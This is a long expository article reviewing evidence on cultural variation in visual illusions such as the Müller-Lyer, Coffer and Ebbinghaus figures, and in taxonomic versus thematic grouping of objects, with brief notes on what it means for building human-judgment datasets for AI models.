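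People who have been blind since birth feel the illusion too. Two studies, from 1972 and 2002, found it at least as strong in them as in blindfolded sighted people, and some of the blind participants in the later study couldn't detect light at all. These people can't have learned the illusion by looking at buildings. But touch and vision may produce it separately, in which case their results would be weak evidence about what people see.

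### Nine children who gained their sight

A charitable project in northern India has made a more direct test possible by giving free surgery to children with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues (2015), in *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset*, tested nine of these children, aged 8 to 16, whose doctors believed they had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye and covered that eye with a patch for 48 hours. Soon after the patch came off, the children said which line was longer in several versions of the Müller-Lyer figure. All nine chose the line with open fins in every version.

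Henrich and colleagues object that the sample is tiny, the measure of the illusion is crude, and the researchers did not explore how long the children had been able to see earlier in life.

Amir and Firestone defend the small sample by noting that nine children guessing at random would all choose the same particular line only once in 512 attempts. This rules out guessing, but it does not show that every such child would see the illusion. If only 72 percent did, a sample of nine would still be unanimous about one time in twenty. Even so, the cultural byproduct hypothesis predicts that children with almost no visual experience should not see the illusion, so a rate of 72 percent would be nearly as damaging to it as 100 percent.

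The researchers accept that their measure was crude. The children only had to say which line was longer, so nobody knows how strong the illusion was for them, but a yes-or-no measure is enough to show whether they experienced it. The studies of touch used finer measures and found that the illusion was no weaker in blind people.

How much the children could see before the operation is harder to settle. They came from rural areas, and no doctor had examined them at birth. Their parents had noticed signs of poor vision within the first months of life, and later examinations were consistent with cataracts from birth. Amir and Firestone overstate the case when they write at one point that the children had not seen anything before the operation. According to Scientific American's *Illusions in the Formerly Blind*, they could make out hand movements close to their faces. It is still hard to see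 how a child could learn the geometry of rooms from such limited sight.

Studies of other patients support the result. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* describes two children who were susceptible to the Müller-Lyer and other length illusions four to six days after surgery to remove cataracts from both eyes. They were less susceptible to illusions about the size of circles. Some other effects do seem to need early vision. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired in individuals* cites a study of people who had cataract surgery in infancy or early childhood. Those who had lacked clear vision for more than about six months were worse at detecting illusory contours, which are edges that people see where none are drawn. Newly sighted people are therefore not susceptible to every illusion, which makes their response to the Müller-Lyer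 figure more informative.

The remaining case is Gregory's patient, who largely did not see the illusions. He was only one man, and he had gone without useful sight for half a century, so nine children tested under similar conditions are better evidence.

### A second look at the old measurements

The illusion seems widespread, and flaws in the study by Segall and his team may explain why they found groups that hardly saw it. Amir and Firestone reread the original book and found problems with who stayed in the sample, how fieldworkers gave the test, and how the researchers judged which environments were carpentered.

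The consistency check had removed many participants, in some groups more than half. One of its rules excluded people who chose the line with open fins every time, on the assumption that nobody should be so consistent when the lines are close in length. But someone who sees a strong illusion might answer this way. Suppose that 30 people in a group of 100 choose that line on all 12 drawings, and the other 70 choose it on 6 drawings on average. The group's mean score is 7.8. Excluding the 30 lowers it to 6, so the group appears less susceptible to the illusion.

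Something similar happened with the Zulu, whose score, according to the book, is closer to those of the Western groups if nobody is excluded. In their summary, though, Segall and his co-authors say that they also analysed all 1,878 people and that the results were "substantially identical". Both can be true, because the overall gap between Western and non-Western groups could remain even if one group's score changed a lot. But the Zulu were an important group because they were one of only two that lived mostly in round dwellings.

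Fieldworkers also relied on interpreters, and several were not sure exactly what the participants had been told. One reported that after testing 10 or 20 people he felt an impulse to correct unexpected answers. In the remark Amir and Firestone quote, he does not say whether he acted on it, so they go further than the quote supports when they later describe fieldworkers as giving the test in ways that favoured the hypothesis. Still, these difficulties mostly affected the non-Western groups, so they could have created some of the difference or hidden some of it.

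The weakest part of the original study is its measure of carpentry. At each site, one fieldworker filled in a questionnaire about the landscape, buildings and tools. Amir and Firestone compiled the answers and found that nearly all the groups lived among rectangular buildings. One ethnographer saw only one non-rectangular building among the Fang of Central Africa. McCauley and Henrich had named the Suku of the Congo basin as people whose surroundings resembled those of most humans in history, but the questionnaire describes all Suku dwellings as rectangular, "and virtually perfectly so."

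| Group | Surroundings | Strength of the illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of Evanston, Illinois | Modern American town | Strong |
| Zulu, South Africa | Mostly round huts; up to a quarter of houses roughly rectangular | Slightly above average; closer to Western groups with nobody excluded |
| Ijaw, Niger Delta | Nearly perfectly rectangular houses | Below average |
| Bété, Ivory Coast | Rectangular houses, doors and windows | Among the three weakest |
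| Gold-mine workers, South Africa | A mine; some came from areas with mostly rectangular houses | Among the three weakest |
| San, Kalahari | Curved windbreaks | Among the three weakest |

The results from Evanston and the San fit the carpentered-world hypothesis, but those from the four groups between them in the table don't. Segall and his co-authors acknowledged this in a section on inconsistencies in their data, where they called the miners' low score surprising. They still preferred their hypothesis because they knew of no better one.

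Later studies had mixed results. Comparisons of Inuit people on Baffin Island with the Temne of Sierra Leone, and of different communities within Zambia and Ghana, supported a link with carpentry. But in a 1970 study of Xhosa people in South Africa, rural participants saw a stronger illusion than urban ones and did not differ from white South Africans.

Amir and Firestone also ran modern statistical tests on Rivers's figures. Of the 15 comparisons between his groups, five showed a significant difference, but three of those five compared people tested with different versions of the instrument. In the other two, the Murray Islanders saw a weaker illusion than the English, and the Urali and Sholaga saw a stronger one than the Toda. The Urali and Sholaga did not differ significantly from the English, so their first place in the ranking may be luck. But they lived in thatched huts in the jungle,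 and the carpentered-world hypothesis gives no reason to expect them near the top.

Schooling and familiarity with printed drawings might also explain some differences between groups. PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* reports on an experiment that found no effect of learning to read on visual illusions. The researchers recommend replicating the older cross-cultural studies.

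### Creating an illusion or changing its strength

In reply to the study of the nine children, Henrich and colleagues say their point is that the strength of some illusions varies between populations, "not that all illusions are produced only by experience." This is more modest than the 2010 paper's claim that growing up among carpentered corners might "create and perpetuate" the illusion. The 2022 article still says that Kalahari hunter-gatherers did not see it at all.

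The evidence is strongest against the claim that culture creates the illusion. The guppies and the newly sighted children showed it with little or no relevant visual experience, and blind people experience it by touch with no visual experience at all. A defender of the claim would have to explain why a child who has seen only moving shadows has enough visual experience to see the illusion, while a sighted adult in a village does not.

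Very little of this evidence bears on whether the illusion is stronger in some groups of people than in others. Experiments on guppies can't show whether the Toda and the English see it equally strongly, and the children's answers contain no measure of strength. The natural scenes are more relevant, because they suggest that adding buildings to a person's surroundings should make no difference. The studies of touch are also more relevant, because people who had never seen a building felt the illusion at full strength. Both count against living among buildings as the explanation for any variation between groups, but neither shows that the groups don't vary.

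Visual experience does seem to affect the illusion's strength, but in an unexpected direction, since more experience goes with a weaker illusion, if anything. Children see a stronger illusion than adults, including in the data that Segall and his co-authors collected. They conceded that the age trends didn't support their hypothesis, but argued that a real test would need younger children. *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* reports that children aged 4 to 17 with visual impairments from birth see a stronger illusion than other children. Among the children with impairments, the illusion was weaker in those who were older or had used aids such as magnifiers. Children who receive such aids may differ in other ways, so the aids may not be the cause.

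This suggests a way to reconcile the results from the San with those from the nine children. Perhaps everyone starts out with the illusion, and experience then weakens it, faster or further in some places than in others. Adults in some groups might then hardly see it, although they saw it as small children. This would reverse the carpentered-world hypothesis, because buildings would have to preserve the illusion rather than create it. Researchers could test this well by measuring young children and adults in both kinds of environment, with the same instrument and with exclusion rules set in advance. So far it is a guess that fits several scattered findings.

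Some of the results that count against the carpentered-world hypothesis are still differences between groups. If the rural Xhosa really do see a stronger illusion than the urban Xhosa, then the illusion varies between populations for some other reason. Or the differences may come from interpreters, instruments and exclusions, as Amir and Firestone suspect. The old data are too poor to tell. *An Evolutionary Hypothesis for White's Illusion* (2026) discusses a different illusion, in which identical grey bars look lighter or darker among black and white stripes. It allows for a mechanism that everyone shares, with settings that vary. That is a reasonable position on the Müller-Lyer illusion too, but the paper relies partly on Segall's study for its evidence of variation, so it adds no independent support.

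Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* has since called the carpentered-world hypothesis widely disputed, though Amir herself thinks upbringing may affect attention and memory, and so what people report seeing. Kroupin and Davis, two of Henrich's co-authors on the 2022 article, have looked for effects of culture in other figures. *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, which they wrote with colleagues, compares people along a range from rural to urban life.

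### What a model would copy

Suppose that one group sees the two lines as equal when the arrowhead line is 28 percent longer, and another group when it is 10 percent longer. If the arrowhead line is 20 percent longer, the first group says the line with open fins is longer, and the second group says the arrowhead line is longer. The groups disagree only between 10 and 28 percent, so a model trained on the first group's judgments would be wrong about the second group only in that range. If culture created the illusion and the second group had none, the model would be wrong about them from 0 to 28 percent.

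If the two groups' answers are merged and the first group supplies 80 percent of them, a model trained to match the majority will show that group's illusion in full. A model trained on probabilities will give the line with open fins an 80 percent chance of looking longer in every drawing between 10 and 28 percent, so neither model will show an illusion of intermediate strength.

Whether these differences matter depends on the model's purpose. A model that measures cracks in a bridge should not show the illusion, but one that predicts how a diagram will look to its readers should, preferably as strongly as those readers experience it. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) separates the two purposes when testing models that answer questions about pictures, using some prompts that ask which line looks longer and others that ask which is actually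 longer. A model that has learned human judgments well should be able to answer the two questions differently.

An engineer who wanted to adjust the illusion for readers in different countries would have little evidence to work from. For Zulu readers, the size of the correction would depend on whether the engineer accepted a 1960s rule about which participants' answers to exclude.

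## What do the studies of illusions in Namibia show?

Kroupin, Davis and their colleagues have collected newer data in Namibia. Their best-known result concerns the Coffer illusion, a grey pattern by the vision scientist Anthony Norcia. The pattern contains both rows of rectangular panels and 16 circles, but most first-time viewers see only the rectangles, according to Scientific American's *Illusion of the Week*.

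That may be true only of the magazine's readers. In the preprint *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97 percent of participants in the United States and Britain saw only rectangles or saw them first. Among the Himba, semi-nomadic cattle herders in northern Namibia, 96 percent of participants from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first.

### Rectangles or circles

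After each person's first answer, the researchers asked whether the picture contained any other shapes. They also tested people in a Namibian town. The full breakdown, in percent, comes from blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025):

| Shapes reported | US and UK | Namibian town | Himba villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rectangles | 81 | 1 or fewer | Under 2 |
| Rectangles, then circles | 17 | 13 | Under 3 |
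| Circles, then rectangles | 3 | 67 | 48 |
| Only circles | 0 | 19 | 48 |

The preprint's abstract gives no sample sizes, but if under 2 percent of the villagers saw only rectangles, and at least one did, there must have been more than 50 villagers. A reversal this complete in a group that large can't plausibly be due to chance.

The town had more rectangular buildings than the villages, and the results only partly support the idea that such surroundings make people see rectangles, although blue News presents them as support for it. About 86 percent of the townspeople still saw circles first, much closer to the villagers than to the Americans and Britons. The main difference from the villagers was that more townspeople went on to report both shapes, about 80 percent compared with about half of the villagers and a fifth of the Americans and Britons.

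The Western participants were the most likely to miss one of the two shapes. In *育った環境で「見える世界」が違う* (川勝, 2026), a Himba woman is astonished that people from cities can't find the round shapes.

The Coffer pattern contains both shapes, so it has two correct descriptions, like the wire-frame cube but unlike the Müller-Lyer lines. The two groups differ in which shape they see first and in whether they also see the other.

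Kroupin and colleagues also showed several other figures to people from the same three populations. In the Café wall illusion, rows of black and white tiles are offset from each other, and the parallel lines between the rows look tilted. In the curvature blindness illusion, all the lines are identical waves, but half of them look like zigzags against a grey background (Neuroskeptic, 2017, *The Remarkable "Curvature Blindness" Illusion*). In other figures, part of a shape is hidden, but viewers usually perceive the whole shape.

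The abstract of *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* reports that rural Namibians often failed to see things that were obvious to the Americans and Britons, and vice versa. The researchers conclude, against Amir and Firestone, that culture affects even parts of vision that scientists had assumed to be universal. The abstract doesn't give results for each illusion or name any on which the groups agreed. An illusion that everyone saw the same way would show that the villagers had no general difficulty with the task.

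Some of these figures also have a right answer. The lines of the Café wall are parallel, so a difference between groups in how they see them would be a difference in accuracy, as with the Müller-Lyer illusion. The Coffer result can't be used as evidence of such a difference.

The wider results appeared in 2025 as a one-page abstract in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's conference. 川勝's article, updated in October 2026, still cites the preprint. For now, only the Coffer figure has results detailed enough to evaluate.

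### How Himba and British people judge size

Psychologists had already spent years testing the Himba on the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. *More Accurate Size Contrast Judgments in the Ebbinghaus Illusion* (de Fockert, Davidoff and colleagues, 2007) compared eight Himba adults with eight English adults. Each card showed two circles, and participants pointed at the one they thought was larger. One circle, surrounded by small shapes, was always 19 mm wide. The other, surrounded by large shapes, ranged from about 7 percent smaller to 17 percent larger.

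To the English participants, a 20.06 mm circle among large shapes looked the same size as the 19 mm circle, an error of 5.6 percent. For the Himba, the matching circle was 19.30 mm wide, an error of 1.6 percent. The Himba picked the larger circle 96 percent of the time, and the English participants 83 percent.

A single card could account for this gap in accuracy. On one card, the circle among large shapes was 19.66 mm wide. The average Himba participant would judge this card correctly, because the circle was wider than 19.30 mm, but the average English participant would not, because it was narrower than 20.06 mm. Seven of the eight cards had a right answer, so getting one more card right raises accuracy by 14 percentage points, and the gap was 13.

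On half of the trials the surrounding shapes were diamonds, which weakened the illusion in both groups. This counted against an explanation based on language that de Fockert and colleagues had considered. The Himba language has no words for geometric shapes, so its speakers might treat circles and diamonds as much the same thing. If they did, diamonds should have misled the Himba nearly as much as circles.

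That study tested only sixteen people, but a much larger one supports its result. In *The ontogeny of visual context effects*, Bremner, Doherty and colleagues tested children and adults in two Himba villages, in the nearby town of Opuwo and in Britain. Participants saw two orange circles on a computer screen and pointed at the one that looked bigger. The orange circles appeared alone in some trials, and in others each was surrounded by eight grey circles, nearly always arranged so that the illusion favoured the wrong answer. The drop in accuracy when the grey circles were present measures the strength of the illusion.

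| Participants | Correct without grey circles | Correct with misleading grey circles | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himba villagers, 11 and older | 92.1% | 79.6% | 12.5 points |
| Opuwo residents, all ages tested | 93.3% | 75.7% | 17.6 points |
| British participants, 11 and older | 93.4% | 47.1% | 46.3 points |

The British participants scored slightly below chance on the misleading displays. All three groups were about equally good at comparing the circles when they were shown alone, so sharper eyesight or greater effort doesn't explain the villagers' advantage.

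The difference appeared in childhood. British children showed a clear illusion from the age of 7 or 8, but village children showed none up to 9 or 10. Some of the younger village children may have been guessing, which would hide an illusion, since they were less accurate overall at these ages. The gap was still there from 11 onwards, when guessing no longer explains it.

Evidence from outside Namibia shows smaller differences in the same direction. In *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures*, children adjusted a red shape to match another in two versions of the Ebbinghaus illusion, the Müller-Lyer illusion and one other. Their average error was 13.9 percent in rural Cameroon, 17.7 percent in urban Japan and 20.1 percent in urban Germany. The gap between the groups did not differ significantly across the illusions. The study also provides some modern evidence that the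 strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between populations, although it can't show why.

### What people see and what they report

Experimenters have to infer what people see from what they say or where they point. Two people could have the same visual experience but describe it differently, perhaps because they understood the question differently or thought a different part of the picture was worth mentioning. This problem is more likely to affect the Coffer result than the Ebbinghaus results.

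Translation is a worry because the villagers' language has no word for a circle or a rectangle. According to blue News, one Himba participant who perceived circles said she saw "houses". Himba huts tend to be round, but the same word from a Londoner would suggest rectangles. Asking people to trace the shapes with a finger would remove most of the doubt about what they see.

About half of the villagers also reported the rectangles when asked the follow-up question, so the wording can't have prevented them from mentioning that shape. A faulty translation would have had to steer people towards circles for their first answer and then stop doing so, which is a possible but strained explanation for a figure of 96 percent.

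The answer "only circles" is harder to interpret. Some people who gave it may have been unable to see the rectangles, while others may have seen them vaguely or thought they had already answered the question. The same ambiguity applies to the 81 percent of Americans and Britons who reported only rectangles. A test without words could separate these possibilities. Participants would see two copies of the pattern, one with its circles disrupted, and point to the copy that had changed. If someone fails until they have learned where the circles are, the difference in answers reflects more than word choice.

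Michael Frank, a psychologist who has compared American and Chinese participants, told Scientific American that the two groups tended to differ on tasks that involved "linguistic descriptions and slow, effortful reasoning processes." Naming the shapes in a picture is at least partly such a task, while pointing at the larger of two circles needs much less language.

Misunderstanding is also unlikely to explain the Ebbinghaus results, because the Himba did better than the English, and people who misunderstand a task usually make more mistakes. De Fockert and colleagues add that the Himba needed almost no more practice than the English, and that neither random pointing nor a preference for the larger surrounding shapes would have produced their pattern of answers. They admit that they can't fully exclude another strategy, such as judging distances between circles instead of sizes. Bremner and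 colleagues included a few displays in which the grey circles made the right answer easier. People who showed the illusion did better on these, which they would not have done if they had just chosen the side with the larger grey circles.

Viewing time is a more serious problem. *Most Findings Obtained With Untimed Visual Illusions Are Confounded* (Bressan and Kramer, 2021) shows that some illusions weaken as people keep looking while others do not, and it lists comparisons between remote peoples and city dwellers among the findings at risk. Bremner's participants took between two and five minutes for 44 displays, so some spent more than twice as long per display as others. If the villagers looked for longer and this illusion weakens with time, the longer viewing could explain part of the gap.

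The difference may still lie in attention, even if it isn't in the reports. Perhaps the villagers' eyes and brains register the surrounding circles just as British people's do, but the villagers are better at ignoring them. Bremner and colleagues tested this by looking at age. The ability to filter out distractions keeps improving into early adulthood, so if it explained the difference, the gap between the groups should widen through the teenage years. But the gap had fully formed by the age of 9 or 10 and then stayed about the same. They conclude that the groups differ in a perceptual bias, a habit of giving more or less weight to the surroundings, which can form early in life.

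This argument depends on not finding a change, and some of the teenage groups were small. Only 20 people aged 15 to 17 took part across the two countries, so the study could have missed a modest widening. The distinction is also less sharp than it sounds. De Fockert and colleagues attribute their own result to the attention that the Himba pay to local detail, and a lifelong habit of such attention would be hard to tell apart from a perceptual bias.

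### Right angles, pictures or school?

The Coffer preprint suggests that people see rectangles because they have spent their lives among right angles. This explanation is related to the carpentered-world hypothesis and has a similar weakness. Himba villages differ from London in the shape of the houses, but also in schooling, print, screens, work and the number of objects in view, so comparing the two can't show which of these differences matters.

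Comparing village and town removes some of the differences, and suggests that something about town life strengthens the Ebbinghaus illusion. The published version of Bremner's study, *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment*, reports a weaker illusion in village children than in Opuwo children across age groups. Ethnic background alone doesn't explain this, because the Himba who lived in Opuwo showed an illusion at least as strong as their neighbours from other groups did.

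But the results don't form a smooth scale from rural to urban. The youngest children in Opuwo already showed the illusion, at an age when British children did not. Yet the average fall in accuracy in Opuwo was far closer to the villagers' than to that of British teenagers and adults. The inclusion of young children in the Opuwo average probably doesn't explain such a large gap, because age had only a modest effect there. The strength of the illusion also did not correlate with the number of years someone had lived in a town.

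An earlier study of adults had different results. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Himba who had moved to town were just as susceptible to the Ebbinghaus illusion as British people were, while villagers who had visited Opuwo were no more susceptible than those who had not. Perhaps living in a town has an effect that visits don't, but people who choose to move may also differ from those who stay. Caparos and Boissin (2024), in *The relationships between urbanicity, general cognitive ability, and susceptibility*, examine one possible difference, general cognitive ability, alongside the usual environmental explanations.

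Schooling is another possible explanation. In *Urban living and access to schooling shapes how kids perceive size*, Goldsmiths, the university where several of Bremner's team worked, says that access to school changes how children look at pictures. But The Psychologist reports that the level of schooling made no difference to the results of the study of adults.

Learning to read, at least, doesn't seem to be the cause. In *Do illiterates have illusions?*, Arunkumar, Van Paridon and colleagues (2021) tested 161 adults in Chennai, India, and found no effect of literacy on illusions. According to PsyPost, they matched the groups for socioeconomic status and showed everyone 22 illusions and 22 similar pictures without the illusory effect. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether two lines were the same length.

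These questions could miss a moderate change in an illusion's strength. Because everyone lived in the same large city, people who couldn't read had still spent years among buildings, signs and pictures. The study therefore does a good job of isolating the effect of literacy, but it doesn't show whether pictures and buildings affect how people see the illusions.

Experience with pictures may be the strongest alternative to experience with right angles as an explanation. Himba villages contain few pictures, if any, and evidence from elsewhere suggests that people have to learn some ways of seeing them. Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults*, used photographs reduced to patches of pure black and white. American adults who have seen the original photograph usually recognize its subject in the patches straight away.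 The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers with little exposure to modern visual media, often did not recognize it even after seeing the original.

Experience with pictures could affect how people see the Coffer figure. To see its rectangles as sunken panels, a viewer has to interpret light and dark lines on a flat page as the edges of something with depth. Someone who grew up with photographs and drawings may do this automatically, whatever the shape of their house.

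People's work could also affect how they see illusions. Himba herders have to recognize individual cattle by their markings, and de Fockert and colleagues suggest that this trains them to look at details. This idea is more plausible because *Specific Visual Expertise Reduces Susceptibility to Visual Illusions* links expertise in reading medical images with weaker illusions. Herding might help to explain the Ebbinghaus results, but it is less clear why it would make people see circles before rectangles.

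Researchers could test the effect of right angles fairly directly by showing the Coffer figure to people who live in rectangular houses but have few pictures and little schooling. These people should see rectangles if the right-angle hypothesis is correct and circles if the picture hypothesis is correct. The questionnaires from Segall's study show that many rural African communities lived in rectangular houses in the 1960s.

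### What a model builder could use

Suppose a company hires only Americans and Britons to describe the Coffer figure. About 97 percent of them mention rectangles first, so the noise ceiling is close to 100 percent, and a model that answers "rectangles" nearly reaches it. An engineer looking at these data would have no reason to suspect that other people see the picture differently. If the company hired only Himba villagers, the ceiling would be almost as high, but the correct answer would be "circles". Strong agreement among raters is therefore poor evidence that people elsewhere would agree with them.

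In this case, a follow-up question asking whether the picture contains any other shapes raises the share of Americans and Britons who mention circles from 3 percent to about 20 percent. A human reference could record both answers and mark which shape each person noticed first. A model could then learn that the picture contains both rectangles and circles.

The preprint notes that the pictures used to train machines come overwhelmingly from surroundings full of right angles. Adding photographs of round huts would make the pictures more varied, but no collection of photographs would reproduce the villagers' experience if they see circles because they have little experience of pictures. An engineer who wants a model to match the villagers' answers has better reason to collect those answers than to change the scenes in the training pictures.

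## Do people in different cultures group objects differently?

Alignment datasets mostly record judgments of similarity, which, unlike judgments of a circle's size, can't be checked by measurement. Psychologists have compared such judgments across cultures using a task very similar to the odd-one-out task. People see three things, such as a cow, a chicken and grass, and say which two go together.

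A cow and a chicken are a taxonomic match because they are the same kind of thing, while a cow and grass are a thematic match because they belong together in a scene or an activity. *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (Ji, Zhang and Nisbett, 2004) describes a 1972 study in which the psychologist L.-H. Chiu gave American and Chinese children sets of three pictures. When the pictures showed a man, a woman and a child, the American children tended to choose the man and the woman because both are adults, while the Chinese children tended to choose the woman and the child because the mother takes care of the child.

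### The same question in Chinese and in English

The two groups of children also spoke different languages, and language can affect grouping. For instance, American children shift from thematic towards taxonomic matches when they hear a noun. Ji and colleagues therefore tested bilingual students. They recruited 43 European American and 131 Chinese students at the University of Michigan, and 119 Chinese students at Beijing University.

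Each student read ten sets of three simple words, mixed with ten sets that disguised the purpose of the test, and chose the two most closely related words in each set. A student could pair a monkey with a panda (a taxonomic pair) or with bananas (a thematic pair). The Americans answered in English, and the researchers randomly assigned each Chinese student to answer in Chinese or English. A student's score was the number of thematic pairs minus the number of taxonomic pairs, so a positive score means a preference for thematic pairs.

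The European Americans clearly preferred taxonomic matches, and none of the Chinese groups did. These are the average scores for the Chinese students:

| Students | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| From mainland China, in Michigan | 4.64 | −0.50 |
| From mainland China, in Beijing | 3.24 | 1.63 |
| From Hong Kong, in Michigan | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| From Singapore, in Michigan | 1.38 | −0.38 |

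Of the 30 possible pairs in the word sets, 14 counted as thematic and 11 as taxonomic, so someone who chose at random would lean slightly thematic, with an average score of 1. Compared with that baseline, the students from Hong Kong and Singapore had no clear preference either way. But everyone judged the same sets, so the comparison with the Americans is still fair. The Chinese students in Michigan differed significantly from the Americans even when both groups answered in English.

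A second study used balanced sets, each with one thematic and one taxonomic pair. This time, 59 students in Hong Kong and 57 in Beijing took the test in both languages, about two weeks apart. The Hong Kong students preferred thematic matches about equally in both languages. The Beijing students preferred them more strongly in Chinese than in English.

Ji and colleagues think this is because people in Hong Kong start learning English at about three and grow up using both languages together. Mainland students learn English later, mostly in the classroom, and may associate it with a different way of thinking. If the structure of Chinese or English caused the shift, the Hong Kong students should have shown it too.

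The size of the shift is uncertain. The five-point drop among mainland students in Michigan comes from only 25 people, while the larger group in Beijing dropped by 1.6 points. But the direction of the shift matters to anyone collecting judgments through an English-language platform. Levels, the dataset used to test AligNet, required raters to be fluent in English. Adding Chinese raters under the same rule might make Chinese and American judgments look more alike than if each group used its first language.

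It is less clear whether other cues can produce the same shift. Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* that images associated with a culture can change how the same people think. But in six experiments in Hong Kong, cues of this kind did not change how people explain behaviour.

### Analytic and holistic thought

Richard Nisbett and his colleagues developed a theory to explain these results and many others. They argue that Westerners, particularly European Americans, think analytically, separating an object from its surroundings and using its properties to assign it to a category. They argue that East Asians think holistically, attending more to the surroundings and to relationships between things. An analytic thinker would pair the cow with the chicken, and a holistic thinker would pair it with the grass.

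The theory attributes the difference to social life. Chinese families and schools teach children to pay attention to other people and their relationships, and the children then apply this habit to objects, whereas American upbringing puts more value on individual autonomy. Ji and colleagues cite observations of mothers and children playing with a toy truck. The American mothers talked about the truck and its wheels, while the Japanese mothers used it to practise giving, receiving and saying thank you.

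The theory also covers perception. When people judged whether a rod inside a tilted frame was vertical, the frame influenced East Asians more than European Americans. After watching fish on a screen, Japanese participants remembered more about the background than Americans did. When grouping unfamiliar objects, Chinese participants tended to put together things that shared many features, while Americans preferred a rule about a single feature.

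If all these results have the same cause, they should replicate, and a person who gives holistic answers on one task should tend to do so on the others. The theory would then be useful to someone building a human reference, because a short test of a few habits could predict how a group of raters would judge thousands of objects.

### Twelve tasks, five differences

Many of the original experiments were small. *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?* describes the evidence for basic differences in attention and perception as inconsistent and notes that researchers have replicated few of the studies. Cao, Carstensen and colleagues (2024), in *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, repeated a range of these experiments online with American and Chinese adults. Five tasks showed robust differences in the expected direction, five showed no difference,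 and two showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

One result that replicated was that Chinese participants gave more weight to the background when describing pictures from memory. They were also more likely to explain behaviour by a person's situation rather than their character. A difference in preference for unusual things did not replicate. In an earlier study, European Americans choosing between pens of two colours had picked the rarer colour more often than East Asians. When Cao and colleagues replaced the pens with digital dinosaur stickers, participants from the two countries did not differ.

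Adults may not care which dinosaur they get. *Cognitive diversity in context*, by Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024), offered the same choice to children aged 3 to 12, who presumably care more. Of the Chinese children, 76 percent chose the unusual sticker, compared with 61 percent of the American children, the reverse of the original finding. The children's descriptions of pictures differed slightly in the expected direction. American children mentioned the main object first in 86 percent of their descriptions, and Chinese children in 81 percent.

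Carstensen, Cao and colleagues point out that five successes out of twelve is about normal for psychology, so the low rate doesn't count especially against cross-cultural research. Cao and colleagues also found that a person's score on one task did little to predict their score on another, which is a bigger problem for the theory. In 2010, Na and colleagues had likewise found little evidence that individuals have a consistent style across ten measures of analytic and holistic thinking and ten of social orientation.

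Two countries can still differ on several tasks for separate reasons. Schools in one country might spend more time on classification, which would affect whether people group the cow with the chicken. Storytellers in the other might dwell on the setting, which would affect how people describe pictures. These differences could arise without any general style of thought. In that case, a test of one habit would not reveal the other, and the only way to find out how a population groups objects would be to ask its members to group objects.

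*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published psychology findings with samples from many countries, and found that the size of an effect depended more on which effect was being tested than on who took part or where. This is weak evidence about whether a dataset of similarity judgments would look the same in another country, because most of the effects were differences between two versions of a task. For example, a change of wording could raise the share of thematic answers from 40 to 50 percent in one country and from 60 to 70 percent in another. The effect would be the same size in both countries, even though people in the second gave more thematic answers to both versions.

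### Vietnam

Findings from the triad task have replicated better. *Re-examining cross-cultural similarity judgments using language statistics* (Le, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested people in the United States, mainland China and Vietnam with 105 sets of three words. For each set, participants chose which of two words was more closely related to the third, such as whether grass or chicken was more closely related to cow. Participants were mostly young and recruited through student groups, and they did the task in their own language.

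| Country | Participants analysed | Thematic answers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 149 | 65% |
| Vietnam | 110 | 60% |
| United States | 119 | 56% |

The difference between China and the United States, which Ji and colleagues also found, was statistically significant but modest. Individual scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 11 percentage points in China and 17 in the United States. If scores roughly follow a bell curve in each country, a randomly chosen American would give more thematic answers than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about one time in three.

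Americans also chose more thematic than taxonomic matches in this study, whereas the Americans in Ji's study preferred taxonomic ones. The choice of words therefore affects which type of match a population appears to prefer overall, so only a comparison on the same items can show a cultural difference.

Vietnam has strong historical ties to Chinese culture, so under the theory we would expect Vietnamese answers to resemble Chinese ones. Instead, they fell between the two other countries' answers and did not differ significantly from either. This gives no support to the idea that people across East Asia share a thematic preference, but it doesn't refute the theory, since a real resemblance to China would be hard to rule out with these numbers.

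The Vietnamese result also depends on who stayed in the sample. Le and colleagues included ten attention checks, which told participants which word to choose, and excluded anyone who missed three or more. This rule removed 31 percent of the Vietnamese participants, 8 percent of the Chinese and 4 percent of the Americans. Excluding people for a single mistake, as originally planned, would have left only 57 Vietnamese participants. Le and colleagues suggest that some people in Vietnam were unfamiliar with attention checks and were exploring how they worked. The rules that screened the THINGS workers could have skewed that sample similarly.

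### Ideas of similarity or everyday experience?

As another explanation for the gap between China and the United States, Le and colleagues proposed that people everywhere might judge similarity in the same way but draw on different experiences. Someone who often hears about cows and grass together might find them more closely related than someone who more often hears about cows and chickens, even if both weigh kinds and scenes equally.

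To test this, Le and colleagues used fastText, a program that learns a list of 300 numbers for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar company get similar lists. The researchers measured the distance between cow and grass and between cow and chicken, using cosine similarity turned around so that a larger number means less alike. If the distance is 0.7 for grass and 0.3 for chicken, the predicted share of people choosing grass is:

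0.3 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 30 percent

They made these predictions separately from English, Mandarin and Vietnamese text, then checked which set best matched the answers in each country. English text best predicted the American answers, and Mandarin text best predicted the Chinese answers. Vietnamese and Mandarin text both helped predict the Vietnamese answers, and Mandarin had the larger estimated effect. In every country, all three languages together predicted the answers better than the local language alone. Either the local text reflects people's experience noisily, or it misses something that the other languages capture.

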